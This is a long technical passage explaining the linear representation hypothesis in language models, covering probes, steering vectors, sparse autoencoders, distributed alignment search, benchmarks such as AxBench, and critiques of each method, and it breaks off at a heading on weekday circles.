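At the last step, the reading vectors are easy to find because they are differences between unembedding vectors. In the example, b₁ could be "queen" minus "king" and b₂ could be "roi" minus "king". Park and colleagues wanted a matrix M that turns each reading vector into its writing vector, f = Mb. They found M by looking for a new dot product, bᵢᵀMbⱼ, that makes separable concepts perpendicular, which they call the causal inner product.

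The condition b₁ᵀMb₂ = 0 means that Mb₁ has an ordinary dot product of zero with b₂. An inner product also requires b₁ᵀMb₁ to be positive, so Mb₁ has a positive dot product with b₁. Mb₁ therefore meets both conditions on a writing vector, and if enough separable concepts exist to span the space, it is the only direction that does. In the example, M has diagonal entries of 1.64 and 0.36 and off-diagonal entries of 0.48, and it sends b₁ to (1, 0) and b₂ to (0.8, 0.6).

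Park and colleagues estimated M from the vocabulary because nobody has a list of thousands of separable concepts with their directions. They assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated among words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For instance, learning that a random word is French should give little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

A vocabulary of just the four royal words shows why this works. Measured from their average, the words' vectors are ½b₁ + ½b₂, ½b₁ − ½b₂, −½b₁ + ½b₂ and −½b₁ − ½b₂. The cross terms cancel in the covariance matrix, which leaves

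Cov(w) = ¼(b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) = ¼M⁻¹.

The inverse of the covariance is therefore 4M, which is the causal inner product up to a scale factor. Park and colleagues also use M = Cov(w)⁻¹ for real models. Requiring right angles between concepts leaves one free scale per concept, and they say they have no principle for choosing these scales, so they take the simplest option. If two concepts were correlated across the vocabulary, the cross terms would not cancel and the estimate would be inaccurate.

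They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the pair's difference vector onto it. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with this direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing and part, such as "bus" and "seats". The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French Wikipedia text from Spanish, while the gender direction did not. Adding the writing vector for gender made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the".

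### Why the theory covers only the last layer

These proofs use the fact that log-odds are linear in x, which is true only when just W_U and the softmax remain. Earlier layers are followed by nonlinear blocks, so parallel unembedding vectors do not by themselves show how those layers store gender. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. The J-lens provides a rough substitute, with J_lᵀ(w_queen − w_king) as the reading vector for layer l, but it is only as accurate as the average Jacobian's approximation of the later layers.

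This limit matters because most of the experimental evidence comes from other layers. Lee and colleagues note that probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle layers. In one comparison of six features, including sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, they worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Several of the reported nonlinear representations were in the last layer. It is still an open question why the evidence for directions is strongest where the theory does not apply.

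### Are the right angles evidence?

Park and colleagues found that most of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts, but much of this would have happened anyway. The causal inner product uses Cov(w)⁻¹, which is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, or subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post, argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2B, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.022.

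The post applied the method to five categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and to an untrained unembedding matrix. In both cases, right angles should mean nothing. It also compared words for joy with the direction for sadness, where one would expect negative values because the two are opposites. All three tests gave nearly right angles. The transformation is therefore a doubtful guide to meaning, since it makes even joy and sadness look unrelated.

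The method partly explains even the pairs of concepts that were not perpendicular. The pairs "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" share a word, so their difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 even if all three words had perpendicular vectors of equal length. The alignment within each concept is better evidence that a concept is a direction, because dozens of word pairs are less likely to point the same way by chance when random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

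### What is left of the evidence on hierarchies?

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a meaningful length, and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. The concepts came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into categories and subcategories.

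The theory predicts that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept, so (v_bird − v_animal) · v_animal = 0. The reasoning is that changing a word from a bird to a fish should not change how likely it is to name an animal.

Made-up categories can also pass this test. Suppose three tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. The category of all three has the vector p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a subcategory with only the first token has c = (1, 0, 0). Then c − p = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with p is zero. The same is true of any nested categories of such tokens, whatever the tokens mean, because the parent's average includes the child's tokens. Estimating each vector from a separate 70% sample of the category's tokens, as the hierarchy experiments do, reduces this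 overlap but does not remove it.

Comparing real parents with shuffled ones doesn't solve the problem. If r is the vector of an unrelated concept, c · r is close to zero, so (c − r) · r is close to −‖r‖². For vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine of about −0.71. The shuffled parents therefore fail the test by a wide margin even if the model contains no hierarchy. Lee and colleagues also point out this weakness.

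Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found better evidence for hierarchy and a simpler explanation. They first observed that words appear together more often when they are closer in WordNet. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". They then worked out that in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from such counts, the directions of greatest variation should separate broad categories first and narrower ones later.

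For a small tree of organisms, the fitted strength of association is 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · distance). This gives the contrast between plants and animals an eigenvalue of 2.71 and the contrast between birds and fish an eigenvalue of 1.80, so the plant-animal contrast comes first in a PCA. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, across many sampled trees of 15 words. The match was far better than with shuffled words and held with or without whitening, so the hierarchy is not a by-product of high dimension.

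But word vectors built only from the fitted formula also passed the perpendicularity test, so the geometry does not show that the model has a special mechanism for steering between kinds of animal. The evidence also concerns the unembedding matrix, not the vectors a model computes while processing text.

### How many features can a layer hold?

Near-perpendicular vectors are weak evidence for the theory, but they are useful for storage. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions a layer needs if it has to store m features of which at most k are active at once. They separate two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of writing vectors, h = Σ_i z_i f_i, where z_i is the strength of feature i. Linear access means that a probe b_i can recover each strength with an error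 below some fixed ε:

|b_i · h − z_i| < ε.

If the decoder can be any algorithm, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, where an algorithm searches for the combination of strengths with the smallest total size that could have produced h. With linear probes, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that at least about (k² / log k) · log(m/k) are necessary. For 50 active features out of 100,000, the sufficient number of dimensions is about 380 with any algorithm and 29,000 with linear probes, ignoring constant factors.

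The upper bound follows from a construction that uses the same unit vector to read and write each feature, with no two vectors overlapping by more than ε/k. Then k active features can disturb a reading by at most ε. Random vectors meet this overlap condition if the number of dimensions is a large enough multiple of (k/ε)² log m.

The lower bound comes from the table of all dot products b_i · f_j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A low-rank table can't have ones on the diagonal and tiny values everywhere else. With too few dimensions, some probe must therefore respond to many unrelated features, and the model could activate k of them whose effects add up. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function to the probe does not help much.

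For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the idea of superposition. The factor k² may be too pessimistic for real text because it comes from requiring every possible combination of active features to be readable. In 4,096 dimensions, 50 active features along random directions typically disturb a reading by about 0.11, as calculated earlier. If they were the 50 out of 100,000 that overlap most with the probe, the disturbance would be about 2.8, much larger than the signal from a feature of strength 1. A model can do well on most text even if its probes fail on such combinations.

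Under this result, a probe must be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of other features, but the writing vectors can overlap heavily with each other, and so can the probes. A feature's probe can even be almost perpendicular to its own writing vector, as long as both are long enough. If all these vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, this freedom disappears and each feature has essentially one direction. Sparse autoencoders learn separate vectors for detecting a feature and for rebuilding the activation, and Garg and colleagues argue that neither has to be the feature's "true" direction.

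### The answer depends on the question

The board game Othello provides the clearest case of a feature that looks nonlinear until researchers describe it differently. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which Nanda and others trained linear probes on OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned from records of Othello games. Probes that classified discs as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified them as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

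Labelling discs as mine or yours gives the same information as labelling them black or white, once it is clear whose turn it is. Suppose the model stores ownership (mine or yours) as +1 or −1 on one axis, and the current player's colour as +1 or −1 on another. The colour of a disc is then the product of the two. The black discs lie at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs at the other two, so a straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature, even if the model represents the board with directions.

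This makes the hypothesis more flexible but harder to refute, because after any failure somebody could look for another description that works. The Othello result is convincing because "mine or yours" is a natural description for a model that predicts moves for both players, and because 99% accuracy leaves little doubt.

By contrast, a linear result for word analogies weakened when researchers tested it more broadly. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", the standard method computes b − a + c from the words' vectors and picks the word whose vector is most similar to the result. According to Lee and colleagues, the 2014 GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on an earlier analogy test but less than 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark with more kinds of relation.

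Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from BATS, yet nearly all of them passed. Their test only required difference vectors to align better than those of random pairs, while an analogy counts as correct only if the right word scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary. A direction can therefore be real but too imprecise to pick out one word.

Frequency in the training data may explain some of the differences between relations. Merullo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, tested whether a linear map could turn the representation of a subject into that of a related object in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The map worked for relations whose words often appear together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. This is a correlation, so something else about the common relations could explain the result.

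### Why might training produce directions?

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proposed two reasons. In their model of language, every word has a yes-or-no value for each hidden concept in a set. A context determines some of these values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word involves royalty but leaves its gender open.

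The first reason applies if gender is independent of the other concepts. In every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" must then equal those of "woman" over "man". So

((w_queen − w_king) − (w_woman − w_man)) · x = 0

for all such contexts. The two difference vectors must be identical in every direction that these contexts span. This is too strict for real language, where few concepts are fully independent.

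The second reason is how gradient descent behaves when a context does settle the gender. The wrong word should then have a probability of zero, which would require infinite log-odds, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this problem, all the difference vectors for a concept turn towards the direction that best separates the two kinds of context, so the cosine between any two of them approaches 1.

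Simulations with three to seven concepts came close to this, with average cosines of 0.97 or more. In Llama 2, the differences between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned best with the matching word-level concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. Like the causal inner product, the proofs are limited to the vectors that W_U multiplies.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, found exact solutions that explain why alignment can stop short of 1. They studied a two-layer network without nonlinearities that learns about objects with two properties, shape and colour. The difference between a square and a circle can be measured among red objects (u_red) or among blue ones (u_blue). If s is the part that these two differences share and t is the part that depends on the colour, then u_red = s + t and u_blue = s − t.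 When s and t are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖t‖² / ‖s‖².

At the end of training, the network's ν is the geometric mean of ν in the inputs and ν in the targets. If the two differences are perpendicular in the inputs (ν = 1) and nearly parallel in the targets (ν = 0.04), the network ends with ν = 0.2 and a cosine of 0.67. If the targets contain no interaction between shape and colour, as with ordinary class labels, the cosine reaches 1, so the earlier prediction of perfect alignment is a special case of this result.

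Deeper networks align better in this theory. Nonlinearities reduce the alignment, so it is weaker just after one than just before it. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3, where removing nonlinearities also helped linear probes generalise to new conditions. The exact solutions assume squared error, two concepts and an output layer that is always optimal, so they can't predict a particular cosine in a transformer. They do suggest treating linearity as a matter of degree that depends on the data.

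### What a testable claim has to specify

Two papers from September 2026 argue that the linear representation hypothesis is not yet well defined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) starts from the arbitrary choice of coordinates discussed earlier. A claim about the model should stay true when only the coordinates change, so researchers have to state which coordinate changes they allow.

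Reading and writing vectors respond differently to such changes of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, a writing vector f, such as a steering vector, becomes Af, but a probe b must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹b to give the same readings. Their dot product stays the same, but the angle between them can change, as it did earlier between x and an unembedding vector. So whether a probe and a steering vector point the same way depends on the coordinates, unless we allow only changes that preserve angles.

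Parallel vectors stay parallel under any invertible matrix, so the subspace claim is more robust. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, either all models with the same output distribution have a given linear property or none do.

The architecture also limits which claims about angles are meaningful. An attention head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of its transpose leaves the output unchanged. The angle between two queries is therefore a property of the chosen weights rather than of the function the model computes. Rotary position encodings, which many models use, narrow the set of allowed matrices, but Yao and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds. The change does not affect the residual stream, so this argument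 does not rule out comparing angles there.

Lee and colleagues propose stating every claim for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset, with an error measure and a tolerance, and specifying whether it concerns how a representation is formed or how it is used. A linear probe can show that a feature is readable, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Their proposal turns one broad hypothesis into many narrow ones, and a result for one model does not automatically apply to another.

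Even this list may be too short for claims that a model uses a direction. In the J-space experiments, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers about a passage but not the language it wrote in, so anyone making such a claim also has to specify the task.

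## How are directions and subspaces found and tested?

In the J-space swaps, the average Jacobian supplied a vector for every word. For a feature such as sentiment or truth, researchers usually have only examples and must turn these into a vector or subspace before they can test whether the model uses it.

### Difference of means

The simplest method records activations for examples that have the feature and for examples that lack it, then subtracts the averages:

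v = μ₊ − μ₋.

For sentiment, μ₊ could be the average activation over positive reviews and μ₋ the average over negative ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, but it keeps every average difference between them, including those unrelated to sentiment. If the positive reviews are mostly about films and the negative ones about hotels, v also points towards films.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound of this kind. For ten concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of examples came from one topic. Each concept's vector was its average minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed set, the vectors had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and their steering score (from 0 to 2, explained below) was 0.306, compared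 with 0.565 for the natural mix. Removing the topic component, v − (v · u)u for a unit topic direction u, raised the score to 0.583.

That repair requires knowing the confound. Xenos and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't. For each concept c, let S_c be the average of hhᵀ over its activations, measured from the common centre. They computed

A = S_target − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts),

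where r sets the strength of the penalty, and kept only the part of v in the span of A's leading eigenvectors. Topic varies within every concept, so topic directions get low eigenvalues and drop out. On the skewed set, the filtered vectors scored 0.543.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. Logistic regression estimates the probability of the feature as p = 1/(1 + exp(−b · h − c)) and chooses the vector b and the constant c to minimise

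−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)],

where y_i is 1 if example i has the feature and 0 otherwise.

The probe can point in a different direction from the difference of means. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the best b is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then b is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate doesn't distinguish the classes on its own, but subtracting it cancels noise in the first, which widens the gap between the classes from 1 to 1.67 standard deviations. The probe is thus a reading vector, while the difference of means is closer to a writing vector.

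*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether probes could recover syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. With 1,000 examples in a 4,096-dimensional stream, some linear classifier will almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only accuracy on new examples is evidence that a probe works. As a further control, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same probe on arbitrary labels assigned to each word and compared its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the real labels. A probe that does well on both may be memorising words.

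### Singular vectors of the weights

The model's weights also suggest directions, without any labelled text. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

W = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, so Wh = Σ_k σ_k (v_k · h) u_k.

The vectors v_k are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), and so are the vectors u_k. For each k, the matrix multiplies the component of h along v_k by the singular value σ_k and adds that multiple of u_k to the output. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) maps (x, y) to (3y, x), and its singular values are 3 and 1.

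The singular value decomposition of W_O W_V, the OV part of an attention head, lists what the head can copy, from strongest to weakest. The decomposition of W_Qᵀ W_K pairs directions at the current position with directions at the positions the head reads. Unlike the separate query and key matrices, this product doesn't depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) compared singular vectors of GPT-2 models with the token vectors and found that many of the singular vectors matched groups of related words.

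Singular vectors must be perpendicular, however, so they mix features whose directions overlap. If two singular values are equal, rotating their vectors within the plane they span fits equally well. The decomposition also covers every possible input, including ones that never occur, so a large singular value doesn't show that the model often uses the corresponding direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

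A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. It computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second counts the nonzero entries of z. In the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, f sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used SAEs with about 131,000 dictionary vectors for the 3,584-dimensional stream of Gemma-2-9B, with only about ten active at a time.

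The objective rewards short descriptions, which need not match the model's own features. If the two concepts in the earlier example, where h was 2f₁ + 3f₂, always appeared together in this proportion, the SAE could rebuild h from a single dictionary vector along 2f₁ + 3f₂. The penalty would favour this over learning f₁ and f₂ separately. The learned features also depend on the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different starting points and found that only about 30% of the features matched in one case with 131,000 dictionary vectors.

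Researchers also have to interpret each dictionary vector, usually by having a language model write a short label based on passages where the feature is active. These labels strongly affect how well SAEs appear to work.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows. Suppose a model answers "(4 + 3) × 2 =" with 14, and we suspect that it first computes the sum and stores it in some subspace. We also run the model on "(1 + 5) × 3 =", where the sum is 6. If we copy the contents of the subspace that holds the sum from the second run into the first, the model should answer 6 × 2 = 12, which isn't the correct answer to either problem.

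With h for the activation in the first run and s for the activation in the second, the copy is

h ← h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh).

The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and trains R on many pairs of problems so that the patched model gives the output the hypothesis predicts. Researchers often repeat the search at many layers and positions, so some good scores may be due to luck. Testing on new pairs of problems is therefore essential, and an untrained copy of the model makes a good comparison.

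### Three tests and their controls

Any of these methods can supply a vector v, a unit vector u or a matrix R for an intervention.

| Test | New activation | What success establishes | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | Moving along v is enough to change the output | Other vectors of the same length, new prompts, measures of side effects |
| Projecting out | h − ((h − μ) · u)u | The output depended on variation along u | Directions that carry as much variance, unrelated tasks |
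| Subspace patching | h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh) | The subspace's contents are enough to transfer the feature's value | Sources with the same value, random subspaces, patches of the whole activation |

Steering experiments need a comparison vector because a large enough push in almost any direction changes the output. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that randomly splits the training examples in half and takes the difference between the two halves' mean activations. This keeps the usual spread of activations and removes only the link to the concept. Because the two means are nearly equal, the resulting vector is short and must be rescaled for a fair comparison. The steering strength α should be chosen on different prompts from those used for the final score. Otherwise, the score is inflated by picking the setting that happened to work best on those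 prompts.

Random directions are a weak control for projecting out, because they are nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so removing one leaves the activation almost unchanged. A better control removes a component as large as the one along u. Even with this control, removing u damages every feature that overlaps with it. In the two-concept example, projecting out f₁ shortens an activation that contains only f₂ by 40%. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may also encode the same information elsewhere.

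A useful check on patching is to use a source input with the same value of the feature as the original input. If the patch still changes the output, the subspace also carries other information.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them responses that a language model had written to include the concept. One task was to detect the concept in new text, scored by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one.

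The other task was to steer the model towards the concept while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 gives 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions per concept, then tested the best strength on five other instructions. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

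| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small addition to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
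| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore steer poorly. A classifier that only counted words (last row) reached 0.914 without using the model's internals, which makes the other detection scores less impressive.

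Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels at least partly explain the weak SAE results. Steering with a mislabeled feature will produce the wrong concept even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect.

### Better labels and better vectors

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation by matching SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They steered by fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value α and adding the SAE's reconstruction error back. Since the decoder is linear, this amounts to

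h ← h + (α − z_f)d_f,

where z_f is the feature's current activation and d_f its dictionary vector. On several of the forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still below prompting.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of features, because the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, and their LoRA scores came from AxBench's own concepts, which were often more awkward. Their results show that some SAE features steer well, but not that most do.

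Prompting may work better partly because its effect varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same response with and without an instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They trained a replacement,

h ← h + α · ReLU(w · h + c) · v,

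where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the activation itself determines how hard to push. This method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

Prompting regains its lead once side effects are also counted. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models, measuring general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness, among other things. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. That average weights eleven measures equally, so a user who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

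They also trained on English examples and tested on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the smaller model's result for English prompts, then its average for the other four languages. All grades run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
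| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, at all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference of means expressed the concept equally well in the new languages but did more than twice the damage, which a test that measured only the concept would not have shown.

Steering vectors sometimes beat prompting. Xenos and colleagues scored truthfulness by multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. For Gemma-2-9B, a short instruction lowered this score from 79.5 to 71.9, while their filtered vector raised it to 92.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reached 80.3 and the instruction 58.7. The comparison favours the vector, because they tuned it separately for each concept but used a simple fixed instruction. On AxBench concepts, prompting still did better, scoring 1.03 on Gemma to the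 vector's 0.84.

For interpretability, comparing a vector with random vectors matters more than comparing it with prompting. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a prompt can work well without anyone knowing how the model represents the concept. A vector that outperforms suitable random vectors is evidence about the representation, even if a prompt would be more useful in practice.

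### Why does steering fail on some prompts?

An average effect can be positive even when many individual cases fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour of Llama 2-7B-Chat. One question measures a preference for immediate rewards by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and averaged the differences between the layer 13 activations over 250 questions. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the topic of the question, which both runs share.

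On 500 new questions per set, Braun measured how much the vector raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour relative to the other answer. The vector lowered this difference on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. If the matching answer is equally often A and B, a vector that only promotes "A" will fail on half the questions. On the worst sets, Braun's vector therefore did no better than one with no information about the behaviour.

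Two properties of the training activations predicted these failures. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences behind it. The other is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of each class's projections. Sets with higher values of either measure had larger steering effects and fewer failures, and both correlations were statistically significant.

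Braun also compared lengths, which makes it possible to estimate the agreement. The steering vector v is the average of the differences Δ_i, so

‖v‖ = average of ‖Δ_i‖ cos θ_i,

where θ_i is the angle between Δ_i and v. In the most steerable sets, the individual differences were about twice as long as v. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long. If the differences within a set have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even the second figure can be well above chance, since 250 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with their own average. The hard sets may therefore still have a shared direction, but one that makes up a small part of each difference.

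Braun tried seven kinds of training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but the share of failures stayed between 29% and 43%. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors were as low as 0.07, yet the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. Even for a behaviour that can be steered well, there may be no single correct vector.

Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The correlations are consistent with this, but also with a behaviour that the model represents linearly at a layer other than 13, or barely represents at all. Braun found that the classes in the hard sets overlapped along the steering vector but hardly at all along directions fitted by a classifier. This is weak evidence of nonlinearity, because the classifier was trained on 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions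 and Braun measured the overlap on those same points.

### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that a subspace patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A network with one input x and three hidden values illustrates this:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

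The first hidden value tracks the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. The input therefore affects the output only through the third.

We can also patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third value. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Projecting their difference, (4, 0, 4), onto u gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output that x = 5 produces, even though u plays no part in the normal computation. The patch uses the difference in the idle first value to change the dormant second value, which then changes the output.

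Patching the first two values in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. A patch that works is therefore suspect if a larger patch containing it fails. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model should complete with the right person's name. MLP layers offer many opportunities for this pattern. GPT-2 Small's have 3,072 neurons and write to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream.

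Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. In their view, a direction that combines an idle part and a dormant part is not necessarily a false explanation. They also attributed the illusions in GPT-2 Small to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

Part of the disagreement is about what the explanation is for. In the three-value network, the patched pathway exists in the weights, and someone could use it to control the output. But no input activates the second value, so the pathway can't explain how the network computes its answers. Real models are less clear-cut, because a direction can be nearly dormant, or dormant only on the prompts researchers tried. Checking whether patched activations resemble natural ones helps but isn't conclusive. Grant and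 colleagues reported in 2026 that interventions routinely produce unnatural activations, some of which are harmless.

### What if the map can be nonlinear?

DAS looks for a variable in a linear subspace, but a model might store the variable along a curve. Nonlinear maps could cover that case, but the test is uninformative if the maps are unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some unrestricted map will match any network to any algorithm for the same task.

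The main reason is that different inputs usually produce different activations. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate variable itself, swap its value, and convert the result into an activation that leads to the required output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed. On the same name-completion task, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights. The patched models gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, although the models could not do the task on their own.

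*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the question of whether a system really implements an algorithm to generalisation and prediction. A map that has merely memorised its training pairs should fail on new names or sentence types, which is a good reason to test on them. Such tests only partly answer the proof, because it concerns whether a map exists, not how easily someone could learn it. A sufficiently complex map could be right about every new input.

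The meaning of a DAS result therefore depends largely on the restriction to linear maps. A linear map can select and combine what the activation already holds, but it can't multiply two variables or look up an answer, so the network must already have computed any product or answer that DAS finds. The restriction applies only to the subspace, so the data inside it can still have a curved shape. For example, the circle of weekdays lies in a plane, and DAS can patch that plane without any nonlinear map.

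## When is a concept a curve instead of a direction?

The days of the week form a cycle, which no single direction can represent. If a model placed them along a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends would be six steps apart, although Sunday and Monday are neighbours. A circle in a plane keeps them adjacent. Such a circle is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a feature's value varies smoothly. Researchers have reported feature manifolds for dates, numbers, colours and places.

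### Weekdays and months on circles

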